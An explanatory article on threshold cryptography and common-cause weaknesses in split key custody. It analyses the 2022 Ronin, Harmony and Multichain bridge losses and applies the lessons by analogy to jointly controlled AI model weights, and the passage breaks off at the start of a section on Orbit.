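# How linked shareholders defeat threshold key schemes: the Ronin bridge theft and split custody of AI weights

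## How a key is split among several holders, and what the split assumes

On 23 March 2022 thieves drained 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin pegged to the US dollar, from the Ronin bridge, according to its operator's figures in Ronin's *Back to Building*. The bridge paid out only when five of nine keys had signed, but Ronin's *Community Alert* says an intruder in the systems of one company, Sky Mavis, obtained all five signatures.

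A threshold scheme divides control of a secret, usually a cryptographic key, among n holders so that any k of them can use it and fewer than k cannot. This is called a k-of-n threshold, and Ronin's was 5-of-9. Each holder's part of a divided key is called a share. The term also covers separate keys that were never parts of a single key, as at Ronin. A shareholder here is anyone who holds a share, not an investor. Threshold schemes exist because a single theft or accident can lose a key kept in one place, and because people who distrust each other sometimes need to control something together.

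Governments could apply the same tool to artificial intelligence. A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Rival states that wanted joint control over a powerful model could encrypt its weights and split the key under, say, a 3-of-5 rule, so that no two of them could unlock the model without a third. The thefts on record involve coins, so applying their lessons to weights is an argument by analogy. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because stolen coins visibly leave an account, while a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

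### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that it cannot open, and the six scientists outside the group each hold a key to that lock. Any one scientist is outside 252 of these groups. Both numbers grow exponentially as the number of scientists rises.

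Shamir replaced the padlocks with a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, and one point does not. Suppose that the secret is the number 7 and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme (the dealer, in the jargon) picks a slope at random, say 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x.

All the arithmetic runs modulo 11, which means that one keeps only the remainder after division by 11, much as hours wrap round on a clock. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

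- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The dealer gives one share to each person, then destroys the slope and the secret.

Suppose the first two people combine their points, (1, 10) and (2, 2). As x rises by 1, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The second and third people can do the same. Their slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The first and third people can also recover the secret, but they have to divide by 2 modulo 11 to find the slope.

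One shareholder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first shareholder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random from eleven equally likely values, so seeing the share makes no secret more or less likely than before.

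Taking remainders modulo 11 keeps the second share from revealing whether the secret is odd or even. In ordinary whole numbers, that share would have been 13. Its holder would know that 13 equals the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be odd, which rules out half of the candidates.

Larger thresholds use a curve instead of a line. Three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. The dealer sets the constant term to the secret, picks the other k − 1 coefficients at random, and gives each holder one point. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime larger than both the secret and n. For every candidate secret, exactly one such curve passes through any k − 1 of the points, so someone who holds only k − 1 points can't rule out any candidate. Blakley independently devised a similar scheme in the same year, using intersecting lines and planes instead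 of curves.

Because k − 1 shares contain no information about the secret, no amount of computing can recover it from them. This guarantee is stronger than that of most cryptography, which relies on the belief that some calculation would take too long. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards body NIST (NISTIR 8214), makes this point. But the guarantee only covers an opponent who has k − 1 shares and no more, and has no bearing on how hard the next share is to get.

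The dealer can draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new points. Old points do not combine with new ones, so a thief who has been collecting them must start again. The dealer can also give one person several points. In Shamir's example, signing a company cheque takes three points. Each executive holds one, each vice-president holds two, and the president holds three and can sign alone. This access rule is already more general than plain k-of-n. The company chose this arrangement on purpose, but a person or machine that ends up with three points by accident can also sign alone.

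### Signing without rebuilding the key

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but ordinary cryptographic software needs the whole key as input, so the shareholders have to reassemble it before they can use it. In Shamir's cheque-signing company, each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a machine reads any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs, and destroys the copy. The machine holds the entire key while it signs, so someone who had tampered with it beforehand could steal the key without accomplices among the executives. Shamir noted that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it holds no secrets of its own, but that is true only between signatures.

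Threshold signatures close this gap by letting the shareholders jointly produce one signature without assembling the whole key in any one place. Brandão and colleagues illustrate the method with RSA, a long-established signature system. An RSA signer writes the message as a number m, raises it to a secret power d, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number N. If N = 33, d = 7 and m = 2, then 2 to the 7th power is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29, the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power, here 3, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the message.

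To split the signing key, the dealer divides the exponent. With N = 33, exponents that differ by 20 give the same result, so the shares 5, 9 and 13 will do, because they add up to 27 and 27 − 20 = 7. Each shareholder works alone:

- 2 to the 5th leaves 32
- 2 to the 9th leaves 17
- 2 to the 13th leaves 8

Someone multiplies the three results, 32 × 17 × 8 = 4,352, and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 29. This is the same signature as before, and no shareholder has seen another's share or the number 7. The toy version needs all three shareholders. Versions that need only k of n shareholders use more complicated mathematics to combine the partial results, but cryptographers have had them for RSA and other signature systems for decades.

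A multisignature wallet takes a plainer route to a similar end. It is an account that pays out only when k of n separate keys have signed. Each holder generates a complete key of their own, nobody divides anything, and the account's rules contain the count. The practical differences between the two follow from this:

| | Threshold signature | Multisignature wallet |
|---|---|---|
| What each holder has | Part of one key | A complete key of their own |
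| What an outsider sees | One ordinary signature | Which holders signed |
| Replacing a compromised share | New shares, same public key | A new key, and a change to the list of accepted keys |
| Who might know everything at the start | The dealer, if there is one | Nobody |

Some organisations want to hide the signers' identities from outsiders, while others want a record of who approved what. If a dealer splits the key, that person or machine knows the whole secret at the start, and a thief who reaches the dealer early enough can bypass the threshold. Brandão and colleagues describe protocols that need no dealer because the shareholders generate the key jointly, so it never exists whole.

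### Bridges and validators

Most of the large thefts from threshold schemes have involved blockchains. A blockchain is a public record of who owns which coins, kept jointly by many computers. Coins on one blockchain do not exist on another, so a bridge locks a customer's coins on the first blockchain and issues claims to them on the second, where the customer can spend or trade the claims. When the customer returns the claims, the bridge releases the coins.

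The blogger Molly White compares the claims to casino chips, which are worth money only while the cash desk can redeem them. If somebody empties the cash desk, the players' chips are worth little. A bridge therefore holds a large stock of coins that a single decision can release.

Before coins move on one side of a bridge, someone has to confirm that the customer handed in claims on the other. A bridge usually leaves this to a fixed group of validators under a k-of-n rule. A validator is a computer whose signature counts towards approving the transactions of a blockchain or a bridge. Fortune (2022) reported that Ronin required five of its nine validators to approve any deposit or withdrawal. White contrasts this with Ethereum, the blockchain that ether belongs to, which had thousands of computers in the equivalent role at the time. The security of a bridge like Ronin resembles that of a multisignature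 wallet with a great deal of money in it. The blockchain's software checks whether enough of the right keys have signed, but it cannot check whether the people behind the keys wanted to sign, or whether they are different people.

### Choosing k

Raising k forces a thief to collect more shares, but it also makes it more likely that the honest shareholders will be unable to act because some have died, lost their device or stopped answering. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 as a robust compromise. With k = 5 this gives nine holders, the same proportions as Ronin's. The key then survives the destruction of any four shares, and a thief who learns four of the remaining five still cannot reconstruct it.

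Shareholders can also block an action by withholding their shares. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideally suited to groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and saw that requiring unanimity would give every member a veto and could paralyse the group. Under a k-of-n threshold, any n − k + 1 members can block an action. That means five holders in a 5-of-9 scheme, three in a 7-of-9 scheme and one in a 9-of-9 scheme. Shamir advised choosing k and n so that a sufficiently large majority can take an action and a sufficiently large minority can block it.

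Brandão and colleagues therefore count separately, for each security property, how many compromised holders a scheme tolerates. The three-way RSA split above keeps the key secret even if two holders are compromised, but it tolerates none for availability, since a single silent shareholder prevents any signature. A shareholder who returns a wrong partial result also spoils the signature, unless somebody checks that result. Replacing one signing machine with this scheme would make the key much harder to steal but the service easier to knock out. For this reason, Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

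### What independence is worth

Some arithmetic shows where the protection comes from. The inputs below are illustrative: nobody measured them at Ronin or anywhere else. Suppose that nine people hold one share each, that a thief breaches any given holder within a year with probability 0.05, and that each breach is independent of the others, so that success against one holder makes success against the next neither more nor less likely. In a 5-of-9 scheme the thief needs at least five breaches. There are 126 ways to choose five holders out of nine, so the chance of exactly five is

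126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.000032.

The chances of six to nine breaches add very little, bringing the total to about 0.000033, or one chance in 30,000 a year. A single holder with the whole key would face one chance in 20, so splitting the key cuts the risk by a factor of 1,500, even though each holder is no more careful than before.

All of that gain depends on each share being compromised independently of the others. Reliability engineers learned the importance of independence from nuclear power plants, where a safety system may contain several pumps or sensors and need only some of them to work. A design flaw, a maintenance mistake repeated on every pump, or a flood can disable all the pumps at once, so multiplying their small individual failure probabilities makes the system look far more reliable than it is. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a threshold scheme, the equivalent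 is a single event that compromises several shares.

The simplest way to put it into numbers is the engineers' beta-factor model. It divides each component's probability of failure into an independent part and a fraction, beta, that strikes every component together. Let beta be 2%. Of each holder's yearly risk of 0.05, a part of 0.049 remains independent, and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 becomes the probability of one event that exposes all nine shares. The chance of five or more independent breaches falls slightly, to 0.000030. The total risk is

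0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000030 ≈ 0.00103,

some thirty times the figure for independent holders. Each holder is exactly as safe as before, with a risk of 0.05 a year. Only the connection between them has changed.

The obvious response is to raise k. The next table gives the yearly probabilities for several thresholds with nine holders. The last column gives the chance that the honest holders cannot use their own key, also assuming that each of them independently has a 0.05 probability of being absent or having lost their share.

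| k (of 9) | Theft, all breaches independent | Theft, with a 2% common cause | Too few shares left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | 0.00000003 |
| 4 | 0.00064 | 0.0016 | 0.0000012 |
| 5 | 0.000033 | 0.00103 | 0.000033 |
| 6 | 0.0000012 | 0.00100 | 0.00064 |
| 7 | 0.00000003 | 0.00100 | 0.0084 |

If the holders are independent, raising the threshold from five signatures to seven makes theft over a thousand times less likely. With the common cause, the same change lowers the risk only from 0.00103 to 0.00100. No value of k brings it below 0.001, because the event that exposes all nine shares gives a thief enough to meet any threshold. Raising the threshold also increases the chance that the owners lock themselves out, by about 250-fold between k = 5 and k = 7, and at k = 9 that chance reaches 37%.

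The floor is directly proportional to beta, which is guessed here at 2%, but it would still matter if beta were much smaller. The common-cause risk equals the whole independent risk of a 5-of-9 scheme once beta reaches about 0.07%, or one part in 1,500 of each holder's risk. Anyone who claims the figure of one in 30,000 is in effect claiming that beta is lower than that.

The model is crude because it covers only breaches that hit one holder and breaches that hit all of them, whereas real events often expose three shares out of nine, or five. Nuclear plant assessors mostly use more detailed versions that allow for these intermediate cases. A larger problem is that the custodian of a key faces opponents who search for a shared weakness because exploiting it takes less effort than nine separate break-ins, while a flood does not target a power station's weakest point. Plant engineers can estimate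 beta from records of past failures, but Brandão and colleagues note that the effort behind an attack may be unpredictable until the attack takes place. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how the risk varies than of how large it is.

Splitting a key can still help when its holders share a weakness. A 5-of-9 scheme with the 2% common cause is nearly fifty times safer than one key with one holder, but it loses most of the advantage its designers would have expected from the threshold.

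### What NISTIR 8214 adds on shared weaknesses

Brandão and colleagues wrote before any of the bridge thefts, as a first step towards federal standards for threshold cryptography. They point out that the values of k and n do not show how difficult it is to compromise the required number of nodes (the machines that hold shares). For example, if all the nodes use an operating system with the same bug, an attacker who finds it may be able to compromise every node at "negligible cost". The threshold scheme is then as easy to break as a single machine with that bug. They note that nodes can also be alike in their network protocols, hardware design, physical location and passwords. They ask anyone who proposes a scheme to state whether its nodes would be compromised by a common attack, by independent attacks, or one after another.

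Their remedy is diversity in software versions, operating systems, vendors, processors and locations. Engineers have long used diversity to guard against accidents, but they consider its use against attackers more complicated. A designer may need diversity at several levels at once before it is reasonable to assume that more nodes are harder to compromise than fewer. Some levels also offer few options, such as operating systems, of which there are only a handful.

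How far apart the shares can be depends partly on the kind of scheme. In a 2020 follow-up, NIST sorted threshold schemes into two tracks, single-device and multi-party. A chip can process a key as shares on separate circuits, which makes it harder to deduce the key from the chip's power consumption. But Brandão and colleagues observe that when all the "parties" are on one chip, we have to assume that an attacker learns something about every one of them. Separate computers in separate buildings are less exposed to this problem, but they need a network between them, which an attacker can also reach.

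Brandão and colleagues also identify two ways in which a threshold scheme can perform worse than expected even when its holders are independent. The first is that more shares give a thief more places to try. If each share again has an illustrative 5% chance of being compromised in a year, a 2-of-9 scheme has a 7.1% chance of failing, compared with 5% for a key held by one person.

The other factor is time. If a thief can keep stolen shares and nobody ever replaces them, each holder's risk accumulates to about 40% over ten years, and the chance that the thief has five of nine shares by then is about 27%. If the holders draw a new curve every year, as Shamir's scheme allows, and lock out whoever has broken in, that chance drops to about 0.03%. Frequent renewal therefore protects independent holders far more than a higher k would, but it doesn't protect against an event that exposes five shares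 in one afternoon.

### The effective threshold

A scheme with linked holders needs a second number besides k, the effective threshold, which is the smallest number of separate compromises that gives an attacker k shares. One can find it by listing every event that could expose shares, noting which shares each would expose, and looking for the fewest events that together expose at least k.

If five unconnected people hold the shares of a 3-of-5 scheme (A, B, C, D and E) in five unconnected places, an attacker needs three compromises, so the effective threshold is 3, the same as k. If A and B sit in one data centre, a break-in there yields two shares and a break-in at any other site yields the third, so the effective threshold is 2. If the holders of C, D and E also use the same flawed signing program, one exploit can yield three shares, and the effective threshold is 1. The scheme is still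 a 3-of-5 on paper, so an audit that only counted keys would not reveal the problem.

A higher k sometimes helps in such a case. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the flaw in the program would leave the attacker one share short, and the effective threshold would go back up to 2. Raising k helps only if the link covers fewer shares than the new k, so it does not help in the calculation with nine holders, where the common cause struck everyone. Anyone repairing a scheme therefore has to know which shares are linked before choosing a new k.

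The list of events should include people and machines that hold no share, such as a dealer who kept a copy of the secret, a device that assembles the key for each use, or a supplier whose update reaches every holder's computer. Any one of these reduces the effective threshold to 1, whatever k is.

The measure counts compromises without weighing their difficulty, though requiring one very hard break-in can protect a key better than requiring three easy ones. It also relies on a list of shared dependences, which will omit any that nobody has noticed. Each omission can only make the scheme look stronger than it is, so an effective threshold worked out in advance is an upper limit on the true number, which cannot be higher than k.

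## The Ronin bridge theft of March 2022

Sky Mavis, a company in Vietnam, built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players buy, breed and battle cartoon creatures and can sell what they win for coins. The game had 2.7 million daily players by November 2021, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto game*. Players used the Ronin bridge to move coins between Ronin and Ethereum.

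Sky Mavis published two accounts of the theft under Ronin's name: an alert on 29 March 2022, which it updated until June, and a post-mortem on 27 April. Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from the company's description of its own failure in these two documents.

### A permission nobody withdrew

Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators. A withdrawal needed five signatures, so Sky Mavis could not approve one by itself. The Axie DAO, which was set up to support the game's economy, ran a fifth validator. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs shared funds or projects by its members' votes. The two reports do not name the operators of the other four validators.

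In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help it give players free transactions. Blockchains normally charge a fee, called gas, for each transaction. Sky Mavis ran a server for the free ones, the "gas-free RPC node" (an RPC node is a computer through which outside programs send requests to a blockchain). The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but Ronin conceded in its alert that nobody had revoked the access.

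Ronin presents this as a failure to revoke old access, which an expiry date would have ended automatically. But the permission also seems to have been too broad from the start. It was meant for giving players free transactions, yet it could produce a signature on a bridge withdrawal worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither report explains why. An intruder who had reached the same systems in November, while the arrangement was in force and everyone knew about it, could presumably have used it in the same way.

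### Five signatures from one break-in

Sky Mavis's staff faced constant spear-phishing, meaning fraudulent messages written for a particular person, and one employee fell for it. The intruder used that employee's access to enter the company's systems and reach its four validators, but still needed a fifth signature. The intruder then found that the gas-free node could obtain one from the DAO's validator. On 23 March, the intruder took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two withdrawals with five valid signatures.

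The company's accounts of the fifth share differ slightly. Ronin's alert lists five hacked private keys, including the DAO's, but then describes an intruder using the node to get the DAO's signature, which would not require the key itself. The difference affects the repair, because ending the permission would stop the intruder from getting more signatures through the node, but a stolen key would remain dangerous until the DAO replaced it. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. In both accounts, the intruder got the fifth share through Sky Mavis's systems, without separately breaking into the DAO's.

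Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days. The withdrawals were on a public blockchain, but according to Ronin's post-mortem, the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. On 29 March a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether because the ether was gone. Until then, people on Ronin kept holding and trading claims to coins that the bridge no longer had.

### The thieves and the job offer

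On 14 April 2022 the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation that the U.S. Treasury identifies as an arm of the North Korean government. The same day, the Treasury added the address that had received the coins to its sanctions list. *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists* (Daniel, 2022) cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic that the thieves had already laundered roughly 18% of the haul by then. The threshold scheme therefore faced a state-backed group with time and skilled staff, which is a harder test than an opportunistic thief would be.

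The best-known detail of the theft, a fake job offer, is less certain. In July 2022 The Block reported that people posing as recruiters for a company that did not exist had approached Sky Mavis staff through LinkedIn. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received a generous offer in a PDF designed to let in spyware. The report cites two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter, and Sky Mavis declined to comment. The Hacker News (2022) and other outlets repeated the story but relied on The Block, so they do not confirm it independently.

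The fake job story fits the company's account of an employee deceived through a social channel. It also fits Lazarus's habits. On the day The Block published the story, the security firm ESET described how Lazarus had posed as recruiters to reach aerospace and defence contractors, though ESET did not connect this with Ronin. The fake job is therefore likely but unconfirmed. The analysis of the threshold does not depend on it, since any successful deception of that employee would have led to the same four validators.

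### Why the dollar totals differ

Published totals for the theft range from $540 million to $625 million, although the number of coins is not in dispute. According to TRT World's *Hackers steal over $600M from video game network*, the stolen coins were worth $545 million on the day of the theft and about $615 million on the day Ronin disclosed it. The USDC, which is pegged to the dollar, was worth $25.5 million on both days. The rest was ether, at an implied price of about $2,990 per coin on 23 March and $3,400 on 29 March.

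The Block's figure of $540 million is close to the value on the day of the theft. Most other figures are closer to the value on the day of disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal $620m From Crypto Firm* adds $592 million in ether to the USDC, *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars* (Locke, 2022) gives $622 million, and Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* gives $625 million. Blockworks and a later notice from Ronin date the theft to 29 March, but both of the company's original reports date it to 23 March.

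### From five to two to one

The bridge nominally required five keys. Sky Mavis held four keys, so a thief needed to break into only two operators, Sky Mavis and any one of the five outside validators. The leftover permission reduced this effective threshold from two operators to one, because it made the DAO's signature available from inside Sky Mavis.

An auditor who had asked who ran each validator would have missed the link between the two organisations, because the DAO was a separate organisation with its own validator and would have looked independent on any ownership chart. To find the link, the auditor would have had to ask who could cause each validator to sign, which would also have covered delegated powers and old arrangements.

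The next table compares what a break-in at Sky Mavis would have yielded under different arrangements. The last column applies the earlier illustrative 5% yearly chance of an independent breach to each operator, and assumes that a different operator ran each of the four unnamed validators.

| Arrangement | Shares gained from a breach of Sky Mavis | Further compromises needed | Yearly chance of theft |
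|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, as it was | 5 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 5-of-9, permission revoked | 4 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 5-of-9, nine separate operators, permission left in place | 2 | 3 | 0.020% |
| 5-of-9, nine separate operators, permission revoked | 1 | 4 | 0.0033% |
| 8-of-9, permission left in place | 5 | 3 | 0.0024% |
| 8-of-9, permission revoked | 4 | 4 | 0.00015% |
| 10-of-18, every operator doubles its validators, permission left in place | 10 | 0 | 5.0% |

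The bridge's actual setup carries the same 5% risk as one company holding one key, so its nine validators gave no extra protection against a thief who targeted the right company.

Revoking the forgotten permission, which accounts of the theft tend to focus on, would have left this intruder one share short. But in the table, this cuts the risk by a factor of a little over four, while giving three of Sky Mavis's four validators to other operators cuts it by a factor of about 250, even with the permission still in place. The 1.1% for a bridge without the permission is also probably too low. A group that already held four of the five shares it needed would have had every reason to concentrate on the five outside validators, and it would have needed only the weakest of them. It could also have taken its time, since even the theft itself went unnoticed for six days.

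### Was the small validator set to blame?

On 31 March 2022 Sky Mavis wrote that the "root cause" was "the small validator set", which had made the Ronin network much easier to compromise. The post-mortem, published a month later, gives the same cause and says that adding validators fixed the vulnerability.

This diagnosis does not fit the company's own description of the attack. Nine validators would have been enough if nine unconnected organisations had run them, because breaching Sky Mavis would then have yielded only one share, or two with the permission. A larger set would not have helped if Sky Mavis had kept the same proportion of it. In the last row of the table, each operator's validator count and the threshold both double, and the thief still gets everything from one break-in. Adding validators does not revoke an old permission either. Neither report says that anyone removed the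 allowlist entry, although Sky Mavis replaced all its old validators and moved to new infrastructure, which may have had that effect.

More charitably, "small" could mean that too few outsiders took part, in which case recruiting new operators was a sensible response. At the time of the post-mortem, Ronin had 11 validators, with three more on the way, a target of 21 within three months and a long-term goal of over 100. If outsiders ran all the new validators and the bridge required signatures from 70% of the 21, or 15, the five shares stolen in March would have left the thief ten short. That benefit would come from the new operators, though, and the number of validators is a poor measure of how many new operators there are.

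Other statements from Sky Mavis better explain the cause. Its co-founder Aleksander Larsen told CoinDesk (2022) that the team had pushed for "progressive decentralization", in which a company starts out in control and gradually gives it up, and that the trade-offs had made Ronin vulnerable. In a blog post quoted by Blockworks, the company blamed the race for mainstream adoption. Other bridges with large deposits also left one company with enough keys to meet the signing threshold.

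### Why five, and what eight changed

According to Ronin, Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five signatures because some validators had fallen behind the blockchain or got stuck while synchronising with it. A higher threshold would have stopped withdrawals whenever too many validators were in that state.

The company does not mention that five was also the only threshold that denied Sky Mavis both the power to move the coins alone and the power to block every withdrawal. Sky Mavis controlled four validators, so it could have met any lower threshold by itself. Only five validators were outside its control, so any higher threshold would have required at least one of its signatures, and a complete outage at the company would have stopped withdrawals. Five was a reasonable choice for the distribution of validators on the chart, but it left no margin, so one signature beyond Sky Mavis's four was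 enough to defeat it.

On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. An intruder with the same five shares would then have needed three more compromises, or four if someone had also revoked the permission. In the table, this arrangement has about the same risk as a 5-of-9 scheme with nine separate operators. It made sense as an emergency measure because Sky Mavis could adopt it immediately, without recruiting anybody.

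Under an 8-of-9 rule, the bridge stops whenever two or more validators are offline. If each validator is independently offline 5% of the time, this happens 7.1% of the time. A 5-of-9 bridge stops only when five or more are offline, which happens 0.0033% of the time. But these validators were unlikely to fail independently, because they had a record of falling out of sync and Sky Mavis ran four of them. A single power cut or bad update at the company could have taken all four offline at once. The new rule also gave Sky Mavis a veto, as it would have given any operator with two validators. These drawbacks mattered little at first because the bridge was closed anyway, but they would have made a permanent 8-of-9 rule hard to maintain.

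### The rebuilt bridge

The bridge reopened on 28 June 2022 after one internal and two external audits. Instead of a single threshold, it now had three tiers, which Ronin's reopening notice sets out:

- ordinary withdrawals needed signatures from 70% of the validators
- withdrawals of $1 million or more needed 90%
- withdrawals of $10 million or more needed 90%, a human review and a seven-day wait

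A $50 million daily limit covered all withdrawals below the top tier. This arrangement makes it easier to prevent theft without causing deadlock, because most withdrawals are small and can go through while several validators are offline. The strict rule applies only to withdrawals large enough that a theft would be ruinous.

The seven-day wait alone might not have prevented the theft, even though it is longer than the six days Sky Mavis took to discover it. The company found out when a customer's withdrawal failed because the coins were already gone. While a fraudulent withdrawal is pending, the coins are still there, so customers have no reason to complain. Someone therefore has to examine the pending request, and most of the protection comes from that human review.

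How much the review adds depends on who the reviewer is. Someone outside the validators' organisations would raise the effective threshold by one. A Sky Mavis employee who worked on the company's network might add very little, since a thief who had taken over that network might also be able to approve the withdrawal. The same goes for the administrator who could reset the daily limit once withdrawals had used it up. The notice does not say who held either role.

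Ronin also created a group of governors, who could vote to add or remove validators, change the thresholds and upgrade the bridge's software. The company compared the governors to a cold wallet, a key kept offline for rare use, and the validators to a hot wallet in daily use. This separates the power to spend from the power to change the rules, but it lets the governors undo the protection that the validators' threshold provides.

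Sky Mavis covered its users' losses with its own money, its founders' money and a $150 million funding round. It did not cover the 56,000 ether taken from the Axie DAO's treasury, nearly a third of the total stolen. The DAO was to wait up to two years for a recovery and then vote on what to do. The DAO's signature had completed the theft. It had more than $160 million of its own at stake, at the price on the day of the theft, yet it had not checked who could sign in its name.

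### The failed upgrade of August 2024

On 6 August 2024 the rebuilt bridge paid out although no one had stolen any key shares. According to the auditing firm Three Sigma, an upgrade that went live at 08:48 UTC had two set-up routines, but only one ran. The other should have recorded the total voting weight of the bridge's operators, which stayed at zero. The bridge required approval by 70% of that weight, so the effective threshold was also zero. Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024) later confirmed in a test that withdrawals with fake credentials succeeded until someone set the weights. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that automated trading programs took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, together worth $11.8 million, before Ronin paused the bridge at 10:15. A cap on each withdrawal protected most of the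 $850 million in the bridge, and the programs' operators returned the coins for a $500,000 reward.

The bridge's governors had approved the upgrade by vote without catching the mistake. Verichains' *Security Audit of Ronin Bridge Smart Contracts* (2024) found another mistake, a critical flaw in the handling of deposits that Sky Mavis had fixed after an earlier audit but that had since returned to the code. Ronin later explained that the August audits had persuaded it to look for a specialised outside service. In October its validators chose one from the company Chainlink, which received ten votes to the runner-up's three, and Ronin retired the old bridge in April 2025.

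## Key shares held by one company or one person, and the limits then set on signers

Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators, so the intruder who breached it still needed a fifth signature. At three other bridges that lost their coins between 2022 and early 2024, one company or one person apparently controlled all the key shares needed for a withdrawal.

### Harmony's doubly encrypted keys

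The Horizon bridge connected Ethereum and other blockchains to one run by Harmony, an American start-up. On 23 June 2022 thieves withdrew coins worth about $100 million, or $97 million according to CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis*. The FBI later blamed the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers behind the Ronin theft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Harmony cryptocurrency bridge* (2023).

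Harmony's bridge had five keys, and any two could release its coins, as the security specialist Mudit Gupta explained in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. This threshold was low even if the key holders were unconnected. If five unconnected people each have the illustrative 5% yearly risk of a breach, the chance that at least two lose their keys in a year is 2.3%, only about half the risk for a single key.

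Harmony said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that it had stored the keys itself, so they were not spread among five unconnected people. It said that it had encrypted each key twice, with a passphrase and a key management service, and that "no single machine had access to multiple plaintext keys". The intruder still decrypted several of them.

*Kill Chain* (Howard, 2026) retraces the break-in, mostly from Harmony's later post-mortem. Someone was studying the bridge by 2 June. On 17 June a fraudulent message led at least one developer to install malicious software, which may have let the intruder read staff chats about how to operate the bridge. Harmony believes that a flaw in another program then exposed the addresses of every server in its private cloud. The intruder gained hidden access to one or more servers and, on 23 June, used at least two keys to sign the withdrawals. Howard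 warns that Harmony is the only source for most of these steps and gave little technical detail.

If the servers were compromised, that would help explain why double encryption failed. A bridge that signs withdrawals automatically has to let its own servers decrypt their keys, and an intruder who controls a running server can presumably do the same. Keeping the keys on separate machines would have stopped a thief who stole one machine, but it gave much less protection against someone inside the private cloud, who could move between machines without facing a second organisation's defences.

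Harmony afterwards raised the threshold to four of five. In *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys*, Ducklin objected that two of the five parties had already proved unreliable, so the new rule still relied on only two trusted ones. Replacing the two stolen keys would answer that objection. Ducklin also asked whether a common cause had exposed both keys, which matters more. With five independent holders, a 4-of-5 rule would cut the yearly risk to about 0.003%. If Harmony kept storing all five keys in one cloud, a single break-in could still yield four of them, and the risk would stay near 5%.

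### Multichain and the arrest of its chief executive

Multichain, another bridge, used multi-party computation to produce threshold signatures. Outsiders could reasonably have assumed that several parties controlled the computers holding the shares, and the team spoke of several "node operators".

On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The Block reported that they also took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and the phrases that restore lost keys. According to the team's statement, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team contacted the operators and found that someone had revoked their access to the servers. All the servers ran in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. Whatever k and n were, control of that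 one account was enough to meet the threshold.

The first consequence was that the people who would normally have fixed a faulty update could not reach the servers. The update had been causing customers' transactions to get stuck since late May. According to ForkLog, the team first regained access on 4 June, when Zhaojun's family let it use his home computer.

A month later, on 6 and 7 July, an unknown party moved $130 million in coins out of Multichain, according to the team's account in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more on 9 and 10 July, which the team described as an attempt to preserve it. The police detained her too, and Multichain shut down. Blockworks' *Multichain* instead reported that the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the first transfer, so it is unclear how much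 a thief took.

The detention of one person thus locked everyone out, which a threshold scheme is meant to prevent. When one account contains all the shares, one arrest, forgotten password or unpaid bill is enough to lock everyone out. Concentrating shares reduces the number of events needed for a lockout, just as it does for a theft.

Giving a colleague a copy of the account's password would have kept the service running, but it would also have let a second person take everything. If each operator had instead held its share in its own cloud account, the police would have removed only Zhaojun's share, and the others could have carried on as long as k of them remained. Distributing control among separate shareholders therefore improves both secrecy and access, which changing k cannot do.

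### Orbit's seven signatures

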